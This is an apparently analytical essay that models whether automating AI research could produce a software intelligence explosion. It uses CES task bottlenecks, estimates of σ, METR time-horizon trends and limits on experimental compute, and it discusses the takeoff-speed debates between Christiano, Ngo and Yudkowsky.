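Unlimited AI labour is a useful limit, but a real laboratory has a certain number of chips. Suppose its AI labour is worth 100 times the human staff (X = 100·L), people can move, and σ is 0.5. The formula becomes

R/L = 1/(α²/100 + (1 − α)²)

Research effort is 4 times the human-only level with half the tasks automated, 55 times with 90% automated and 101 times with 99% automated. It rises no further, because 101 is the sum of the human staff (L) and the AI labour (X). Tadepalli shows that once the automated share exceeds X/(L + X), here just over 99%, there is so little AI labour per automated task that moving some people back to those tasks increases research effort, and every task ends up with the same amount of work.

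Here is the same laboratory with other values of σ:

| σ | α = 10% | α = 50% | α = 90% | α = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 55 | 101 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 20 | 87 | 101 |
| Very large | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

All the rows end with almost the same total gain, but they differ in when it comes. If tasks could replace one another perfectly, the laboratory would get the whole gain as soon as AI could do any one research task, because it could put all its AI labour into that task. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks adds the equivalent of only three human staffs. The next 40% of tasks add 51, and the last 10% add 46. At σ = 0, nine tenths of the gain comes after AI can already do 90% of the tasks.

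The table supports the common argument that bottlenecks are a reason to expect a smooth takeoff, but only for the period in which many human tasks remain. Complementarity keeps AI's effect small during that period and concentrates it near full automation, so it can make a takeoff both later and steeper. As this laboratory goes from 10% to 50% automation, its research effort rises from 1.2 to 4 times the human level. A forecaster might reasonably conclude from this that AI is a useful tool with limited effects, even though going from 50% to 90% would multiply research effort by 14.

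Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than research effort increases, because researchers repeat one another's work. With λ = 0.6, research effort of 4, 55 and 101 times the human level makes efficiency grow about 2.3, 11 and 16 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The speed-up is still concentrated near the end.

If the automated share stays fixed below 100% and σ is below 1, the feedback loop can't keep accelerating, however high the returns to research are. Better algorithms keep multiplying AI labour, but research effort levels off at its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues find an equivalent result for an economy, where a one-time rise in automation raises the level of research but doesn't change the long-run growth rate unless β is zero.

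An acceleration can still begin and then fade. With α = 90%, σ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, progress accelerates only if 1% more AI labour adds more than 0.83% (1/1.2) to research effort. That holds while AI labour is between about 5 and 16 times the human staff. Below that range people still do too much of the work, and above it the tasks only humans can do limit total research effort.

When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling. Research effort rises as X^α, so acceleration requires α·r > 1. With r = 1.2, an automated share of 84% would be enough. Aghion and colleagues also show that in the Cobb–Douglas case an economy can reach a mathematical singularity (infinite output at a finite date) without automating everything. Whether the last few tasks are essential therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

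### The argument for a gradual handover

The idea that AI will take over research one task at a time is also one of the main arguments for the smooth takeoff that Christiano expected. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021, they started from its statement that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after. In the formula, this is the period when α is below 1.

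In a written discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued briefly for a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky had just argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that AI's history will probably turn out to have some odd ones too. Ngo answered that at any point humans will be filling in whatever AI can't do, so there should not be many thresholds at which its impact suddenly leaps. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for early humans because nobody was there to fill the gaps for them, and that the change would have been more gradual if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

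Yudkowsky replied that his own model already included something like this, but he used it for the opposite purpose. He expected that before AI was strong enough to bypass the human economy altogether, there would be industries that are "mostly human plus one thing" that AI does. These would be profitable but would not transform much, so economic output would give little warning of the stronger AI to come.

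The formula partly supports both views. It assumes that staff can move to the tasks AI cannot do, so research effort rises continuously with α, without a jump. But those staff are also the scarce input that keeps total research effort low. Suppose research is divided into a hundred equal tasks, again with σ = 0.5 and AI labour worth 100 times the staff. When AI goes from doing 5 of them to doing 15, research effort rises by 25%. When it goes from 85 to 95, research effort rises by 160%, and because it starts from a much higher level, the amount added is almost 200 times as large.

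Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much AI labour is available when the last human tasks are automated. If AI labour is worth only 3 times the human staff, research effort at σ = 0.5 is already 3 times the human level when AI does half the tasks, and full automation raises it only to 4 times, so the handover is gradual. If AI labour is worth 1,000 times the staff, research effort is still only about 4 times the human level at the halfway point, but full automation raises it to 1,001 times. At the halfway point, it would therefore be hard to tell from a laboratory's research output alone which case it was in. Christiano's picture fits best if AI researchers are still expensive to run when they become able to do most of the work, so that their number and range of abilities grow together.

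How smooth takeoff is also depends on whether AI automates the remaining tasks one at a time or together. The Baumol effect gives developers a strong reason to work on whatever is holding them back, because a small improvement there speeds up research more than a large one elsewhere. This favours Christiano's gradual path, but only if the tasks can be automated separately. If choosing problems, judging surprising results and noticing a flawed experiment all depend on the same missing ability, they may resist automation for years and then all be automated within a single generation of models. The handover to AI would then include an abrupt step, even though people had filled the gaps until then.

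Ngo and Yudkowsky approached this by asking where AI would get stuck. Ngo thought it would be surprising if AI without general intelligence stopped between a person of low ability and Einstein at research, because human brains are so similar. Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck below the whole human range. He conceded that this range is a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. Laboratory work since then looks more like Ngo's gap-filling, with AI doing much of the coding and people deciding what to build. But it provides little evidence about the remaining tasks, which the steepness depends on.

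### How severe bottlenecks are in research

Benjamin Jones applies the many-task function to research in general. In his model, a research manager divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. If machines become infinitely productive at what they already do, the pace of progress rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where s is their initial share of spending. This is the earlier ceiling with shares of tasks replaced by shares of spending, which a manager can look up.

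In statistics from the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive machines would therefore make progress 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. But that third includes buildings, materials and microscopes. If AI can take over only half of it, the speedup falls to 1/(5/6)² = 1.44 times.

Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people now do. Jones calculates that infinitely capable AI that does a quarter of today's human research tasks, as well as all the machine tasks, would speed up progress 4-fold. At 90% of the human tasks, the speedup would be 225-fold. Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, assuming that machines already do half of all research tasks:

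| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Rise in machine productivity needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|
| Below about half | No rise is enough |
| 60% | About 100-fold |
| 80% | About 10-fold |

Raising the share of human tasks that machines can do from 60% to 80% has the same effect as making the machines ten times better at everything they do. Jones applies this to what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If σ is 0.5 and more than half of what human researchers do has to happen outside a computer, even millions of such geniuses would not speed up research tenfold.

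Jones expects superhuman AI to multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and far less in drug development or particle physics. Like software design, AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, but it also needs experiments, which the calculation here does not include.

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that σ = 0.5. The best direct evidence Jones cites for this value is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated the function separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found ρ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the study measured how team members combine, not how people combine with machines. How much a weak co-author holds back a paper may be poor evidence of whether unlimited coding can make up for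 mediocre research ideas.

Jones also argues from history that although a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person's whole working life, economics has not sped up in proportion. Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar comparison for the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people must still decide which matrix to invert. He expects such weak links to delay the large gains from AI until it has taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

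This history rules out tasks that are close substitutes, but it is consistent with a σ of either 0.5 or 1. Suppose arithmetic was 5% of research, and computers made it 100 billion times faster, about the increase in machine speed that Aghion and colleagues report since the Second World War. Research effort would have risen by 11% at σ = 0.5 and about 3.5-fold at σ = 1. Even a 3.5-fold rise would be hard to detect over seventy years in which so much else changed. At σ = 2, research effort would have risen by a factor of hundreds of millions, which would have been obvious. The history of computing is mostly evidence that arithmetic was a small share of the work.

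The list of tasks can also grow. Jones cites a comment by Bronwyn Hall that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics, while the share of important tasks done by people stayed high, partly because new tools create new work for people. If that happens in AI research, the automated share could stay the same for a long time even as AI keeps taking over tasks. Past slowness would then be evidence that new human tasks were appearing, and weaker evidence about σ than the argument from computers suggests.

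### When one failure spoils the whole

Jones suggests a simple way to tell whether tasks are complements, which is to ask what a mistake at one step does to the result. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a project has n steps and succeeds only if every step does, its chance of success is the product of their reliabilities:

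P = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

Unlike the amount of work in the CES function, a step's reliability can't exceed 1, so even nine perfect steps can't make up for a tenth that fails half the time. Improving a step also becomes more valuable as the other steps get better, so a disproportionate share of the gain again comes from the last improvements. If all ten steps are 90% reliable, perfecting one of them raises the chance of success from 35% to 39%. If the other nine are already perfect, the same improvement raises it from 90% to 100%.

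Under O-ring production, AI can also make things worse, which can't happen in the many-task formula if the laboratory assigns its labour sensibly. Suppose a project has ten steps and people do each with 99% reliability, so that about nine projects in ten succeed. If AI takes over nine of the steps with 90% reliability, only 38% succeed. This hardly matters when failures use few resources and are easy to see, because the laboratory can run the project again. It needs 2.6 attempts on average, and the extra attempts add little delay if AI works a hundred times faster. The lower reliability matters a great deal when it leads to a bug in a large training run that nobody notices until the run is over.

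A laboratory in that position will want to check the work before relying on it, and checking is a research task too. Jones expects low values of σ to create such tasks and thinks AI's ability to verify its own work may be critical for automating a larger share of research. If checking makes up a tenth of the work and people have to do all of it, α can't rise above 90%, however good AI becomes at everything else.

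## Whether automation outruns the remaining human tasks

The ceiling on research effort depends on the share of tasks that are automated, so it rises as AI improves and takes over more of them. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which increases AI labour. The remaining human tasks hold research back more and more if AI labour grows faster than the ceiling, and less and less if the ceiling rises faster.

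The table shows research effort in a laboratory with σ = 0.5 as its AI labour grows a thousandfold, at four speeds of automation. At the start, the AI labour is worth 10 times the human staff and can do 70% of the tasks. Each entry is a multiple of the research effort that the staff could manage alone.

| Human-only share after each tenfold rise in AI labour | AI labour worth 10 staffs | 100 staffs | 1,000 staffs | 10,000 staffs |
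|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Falls to 56% of its previous value | 7.2 | 28 | 102 | 341 |
| Falls to 32% of its previous value | 7.2 | 58 | 543 | 5,300 |
| Falls to 10% of its previous value | 7.2 | 97 | 997 | 9,997 |

The first row is the fixed share discussed earlier. In the second row, automation never stops, but each tenfold rise in AI labour soon multiplies research effort by little more than three. In the third row, research effort grows almost in proportion to AI labour, although some tasks always remain for people. The feedback loop can therefore keep accelerating without AI automating everything, provided that automation is fast enough.

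### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli built a model of this race, partly because the simple growth equation counts only the total amount of research labour. That equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and finds it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. The many-task formula avoids the problem because extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do.

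AI progress then consists of gains in capability, which is the automated share α, and in efficiency, which is the amount of research work that a unit of inference compute does on tasks AI can already perform. Unusually, an AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient but not more capable, because in the model, doing a task better is equivalent to doing it with less compute.

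Both depend on the general level of AI technology, which takes over the letter A from algorithmic efficiency in this model:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = c · A^η · Z

Z is the fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers, X is the AI labour they supply, and c is a constant. A 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ% and raises AI labour by η%. The simple feedback loop is the case where η = 1 and every task is automated.

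Research effort faces two limits. It can't exceed all the labour there is, L + X, which in the long run grows like A^η. It also can't exceed the ceiling from the human-only tasks, L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Substituting A^(−μ) for 1 − α turns that ceiling into L·A^(μ/(1−σ)). Whichever limit grows more slowly eventually sets the pace. If we put each limit into the growth equation g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β), the growth rate is proportional to A^(λη−β) under the first and to A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β) under the second. It keeps rising only if both exponents are positive, which gives the two conditions:

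λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Tadepalli writes each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is r_E = λη/β, the same quantity as r in the simple loop. The capability return is r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β), the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The smaller return determines the outcome. Growth settles at a constant rate if that return is exactly 1 and is hyperbolic if it is above 1.

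If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the laboratory gets ever more AI labour for the tasks it has already automated, while its staff remain busy with a set of other tasks that shrinks too slowly. This is the Baumol effect again, as in the second row of the table. There, r_E = 1.5 comfortably meets the efficiency condition, but research effort rises only with about the square root of AI labour, so the capability returns are 0.75 and progress slows.

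Capability gains without efficiency gains fail for a different reason. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the laboratory spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and once research effort reaches L + X, further automation adds nothing. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate then falls. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers. In this kind of growth model, a constant number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

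Both conditions concern the long run, and a laboratory can behave differently before then. In the last row of the table, the first tenfold rise in AI labour multiplies research effort by more than 13, because AI is also removing the bottleneck. With r_E = 0.95, that would be enough for progress to accelerate over this stretch, though it would slow down later. During this acceleration, the laboratory might look much like one at the start of an explosion.

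### How fast is fast enough

The factor 1 − σ in the second condition shows how the severity of bottlenecks affects the speed that automation needs. For the ceiling to rise as fast as AI labour does, the human-only share has to shrink at 1 − σ times the growth rate of AI labour. The lower σ is, the more of the remaining work AI has to take over each time its labour doubles:

| σ | Remaining human-only work that AI must take over per doubling of AI labour |
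|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.61 | 24% |
| 0.83 | 11% |
| 1 or more | none |

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a whole economy. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedbacks outweigh diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not change that result if task automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli regards the speed of automation in this model as the counterpart of capability growth in the laboratory model.

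If a single laboratory automates at the percentages in the table, the human tasks no longer lower its long-run returns, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the efficiency condition. A laboratory with high efficiency returns can automate more slowly, because those returns can offset some of the drag from human tasks. With r_E = 2 and σ = 0.5, taking over 16% of the remaining work per doubling is enough, rather than 29%. An economy that also reinvests its output has a further source of growth, which Tadepalli excludes by holding chips and staff fixed.

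The weakest part of any result of this form is the assumption that automation proceeds fast enough. Each doubling of AI labour must keep automating the same fraction of the remaining tasks, which are increasingly the ones AI has found hardest. If automation stalls permanently, even at 99% of tasks, research effort levels off at a fixed ceiling and the acceleration ends.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives one reason why automation might keep up. In its model of production with capital and labour, machines improve at the next task to be automated about as quickly as at the tasks they already do. Automation then spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, even when tasks are complements, and in the limit machines do every task. Similar rates of improvement are plausible for neighbouring tasks, such as writing a program and debugging it. It is much less obvious that AI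 would improve at choosing a research direction as quickly as it improves at coding.

### Inferring the automated share from task lengths

Applying the capability condition requires knowing how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the speed from time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

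METR has skilled people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. As METR (2026) explains, a system with a four-hour horizon can replace four hours of serial human labour at that success rate, usually in much less time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system can work alone.

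The inference takes four steps. First, line up all research tasks by how long they take a human expert. Second, assume that an AI with horizon h can do every task shorter than h and none that are longer. Third, count each task by the hours it takes, so that the automated share is the fraction of all research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than h. Fourth, assume that long tasks become rarer according to a power law, known as a Pareto tail. If S is the fraction of hours in tasks longer than some starting length h₀, then for longer horizons

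1 − α = S · (h/h₀)^(−k)

The tail index k measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli sets h₀ at four hours and estimates k = 1.31 from the tasks in METR's suite that people had completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the horizon then removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining human-only work. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in that sample. By the formula, an AI whose horizon grows from 4 to 32 hours goes from doing 26% of the work to 95%. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate that growth would take about thirteen months.

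Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion can't rely on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Counting only that part lowers the estimated rate at which the human-only share shrinks from 92% a year to 69%.

The size of the automated share is far less certain than how fast it changes. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Using the upper end instead of the central estimate cuts the estimated human-only share by a factor of 6.6. But if all horizons are off by the same factor, the speed is unchanged, and the capability condition depends only on the speed.

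### What the estimates imply

The shortcut of dividing growth rates, which is sound if staff and technology have grown steadily, works for both returns:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the growth rates of efficiency, research staff and time horizons, and s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software. These are the inputs, with growth rates converted to multiples per year:

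| Input | Central value | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (g_ν) | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 | One estimate from inference prices, three from training |
| Research staff (g_R) | 2.4-fold | 1.9–3.2 | Headcounts at frontier laboratories |
| Time horizon (g_h) | 6.9-fold | 4.8–10.6 | METR's trend since 2023 |
| Software's share (s) | 46% | 31–71% | Algorithmic progress compared with growth in training computation |
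| Tail index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Task lengths in METR's suite and in open-source projects |
| Elasticity (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Economic models, chiefly GATE |

At the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition holds by a much smaller margin. With efficiency returns at 1.07, doubling cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%.

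Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges, which were chosen to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws.

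In a sensitivity analysis, efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, followed by staff growth at 11%, while σ contributes about 2%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

σ matters little here, though it changed the fixed ceiling by factors of thousands. It enters only the capability condition, which the central estimates meet at any value of σ. In those estimates, AI automates 58% of the remaining human-only work each time its labour doubles. Even fixed proportions (σ = 0) would require only 50%, and the capability returns would still be 1.3. A low σ prevents an explosion in this model only when automation is also slower than the central estimate.

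The efficiency condition has no such margin. Inference prices, which carry half the weight in its central estimate, would give returns of about 1.4 on their own. One of the three training estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Those improvements made models just 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would give returns of about 0.1. The central estimate also depends on the staff figure, and would fall below 1 if research effort had grown slightly more than 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

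That could happen if AI was already doing much of the research, because Tadepalli assumes it supplied only a small share of research input during the years in the data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The inference prices cover almost the same earlier period, so the assumption may be tolerable for them. It would be a bad assumption for data from 2026, because counting only human staff would make the returns look too high.

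Tadepalli also argues that a government that wanted to rule out a software intelligence explosion should slow efficiency progress first. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But the government would have to know those returns to within a few per cent to set such a limit, and the estimates of efficiency progress they are based on differ by a factor of thirteen.

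### Why a small role for σ does not settle the dispute

The 2% refers to substitution between research tasks. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks concerns substitution between research labour and experiments, but this model has no experimental compute, since its chips only run AI researchers. If extra AI labour adds little to research effort because the laboratory can't test more ideas, the efficiency condition, which has no margin, also becomes harder to meet. Tadepalli allows for experiments only when interpreting the historical record, where the top of the range for staff growth treats experimental compute as a research input. Combining that top figure with the central rate of efficiency progress gives efficiency returns of 0.8.

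The model also never reaches full automation, because A^(−μ) approaches zero but never reaches it. Eth and Davidson's work for Forethought assumes instead that AI can already do everything. If AI did automate every task, the capability condition would disappear, and only the efficiency returns would matter. These returns exceed 1 in 56% of the draws, so on these inputs full automation would raise the share of draws that produce an explosion by only seven percentage points. The increase would be much larger if the last human tasks proved slower to automate than the trend in time horizons suggests.

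The model also leaves out superhuman research taste. An AI that chose experiments far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task. The efficiency data come from the cost of reaching a fixed test score, which wouldn't reflect such an improvement. This omission probably makes an explosion look less likely than it is, though leaving out experiments has the opposite effect.

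The sensitivity analysis also covers only whether growth accelerates in the long run. Before then, σ still affects how much research a partly automated laboratory gets done. In the earlier example with half the tasks automated, research effort was five times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.5. For predicting the next few years, σ therefore matters much more than the 2% figure implies.

### Does task length measure what AI cannot do?

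The comfortable margin on the capability side depends on the time-horizon method. The arithmetic is simple, but the method must assume that a task's length is what keeps AI from doing it.

Errors in timing people are probably not the main problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. One kind of systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks are longer than the measured times suggest, and the trend itself could be wrong.

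A more serious weakness is that few long tasks have measured human times. METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of the current suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Tadepalli leaves out tasks with estimated lengths, so only 15 tasks above four hours determine the tail, and the longest is 18.5 hours. The result also depends on where the tail begins. Starting it at one hour gives k = 0.52, at two hours 0.73 and at four hours 1.31, whereas a true power law would give about the same k each time. Real research also includes months-long projects, which no benchmark of this kind contains. With k = 0.52 and the other inputs at their central values, σ becomes important, because the capability condition holds only if σ is close to 0.5 or higher.

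Task length also has to track difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and allowed difficulty to rise with human time in any pattern, not just a straight line. Length predicted difficulty well over the whole suite, but made almost no difference between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2023 begins with systems such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of its growth may have come from this easier range. Using METR's slower trend for 2019–2025, a doubling every 196 days, would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.3.

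Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relation between human time and AI success should continue beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. They also cite two studies that found only a weak relation outside software, one on understanding video and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's software tasks are also unusually tidy. Of 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear scope, the tasks have 3.2 on average, and none has more than 8.

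*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would leave the capability returns unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks imply. That comparison covers only four months, and its benchmark horizons are converted from another index. Slower growth would overturn the result at σ = 0.61 only if horizons took more than fifteen months to double, whereas at σ = 0 the condition requires them to double in under six months.

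A more basic objection is that some short tasks may remain human-only. For example, an experienced researcher can take ten minutes to judge which of two experiments is more promising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of work in METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This work included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They kept improving exponentially on coding and other work that a computer can check. Developers can train AI on such work by trial and error, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show.

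Tasks like these can make the capability condition fail even if they are a small part of research today. Suppose 90% of the remaining human-only work shrinks by 69% a year, as the horizon method implies, and the other 10% is judgement, which shrinks by only 18% a year as AI takes it over. After a little more than two years, judgement makes up half of the remaining work, and from then on the total shrinks at close to 18% a year. If research effort grows as fast as laboratory staff have grown, the capability condition requires the remaining work to shrink by 28% a year at σ = 0.61 and by 58% at σ = 0. The slowdown would not show in the overall trend in time horizons until most of the other work was gone. To detect it earlier, evaluators would have to repeat the judgement tests on successive models and track progress on them separately.

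## Whether better ideas can make up for scarce computing experiments

Even if AI took over every research task, including judgement, and research labour grew enormously, a machine learning laboratory would still have to train models to find out which ideas work. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments it can run, and each further gain takes more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find. AI researchers could cut the waste out of the experiments, but after that progress would slow down however many researchers there were. Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he ends up mostly unconvinced.

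Laboratories spend heavily on experiments. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, counting all training that didn't directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing made up 59% of the two combined. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff and include pay in shares and a broader set of research costs. These figures show that experiments are valuable to a laboratory with today's mix of inputs. The effect of making labour a thousand times more plentiful depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments.

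### Where the thirtyfold ceiling comes from

In the two-input CES function, N is research labour, E is experimental compute and w is the weight on labour. Start both inputs at 1, keep E there and let N grow. If ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the experimental term is left:

R_max = (1 − w)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights this is 2^(−1/ρ), so ρ = −0.2 gives 2⁵, or 32. Davidson rounds it to 30. On these assumptions, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make algorithms improve about thirty times as fast as today and no faster. The table shows research effort for other values of ρ:

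| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Sceptics at Epoch AI took their value from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from just under 2 to about 100. He thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, with a thousand times the labour, research effort is already three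 times as high at ρ = 0 as at −0.2.

The figure of thirty also assumes that experiments and labour carry equal weight, and that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort (λ = 1). If experiments carry two thirds of the weight, roughly computing's share of spending, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls to 1.5⁵, or 7.6. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only 8-fold. With both changes, the limit is 3.4. If labour carries two thirds of the weight and λ is 1, the limit is 243. So even people who agreed on ρ could disagree by a factor of seventy about how fast progress could get.

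### What the laboratories' own spending suggests

Data from factories is a doubtful guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method applies the definition of σ to what the companies bought, on the assumption that each company minimises its costs. With p_N for the wage and p_E for the price of computing, this gives

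ln(E/N) = σ · ln(p_N/p_E) + constant

Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and computing per employee rose even faster than the relative price of computing fell. If computing and labor were strong complements, the companies would have kept computing per employee nearly constant and spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it. The estimate, σ = 2.58, implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

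This version treats a given amount of computing as equally useful whatever size of model the company is working on. Perhaps it isn't, because an idea for a very large model may need testing on fairly large models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E/T, where T is the compute that goes into training the company's models. The price of one such experiment is p_E·T, so it rises when the frontier models grow faster than computing gets cheaper. The equation becomes

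ln(E/N) = σ · ln(p_N/p_E) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Laboratories may also learn from experiments much smaller than the frontier model. If tests at a thousandth of its size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but this doesn't change the estimate of σ as long as that factor stays the same over the years.

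The same facts can support both answers. In an invented example, computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow 100-fold, and a laboratory uses 100 times as much research computing per employee. If we measure total compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a 100-fold rise in use per employee, so σ is 2. If we measure near-frontier experiments instead, σ is 0, because each one became ten times as expensive relative to wages and the laboratory still ran as many per employee as before.

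Whitfill and Wu checked whether their choice of data mattered. The numbers in brackets are standard errors:

| Data or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages in place of company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
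| Adjusted price of computing | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

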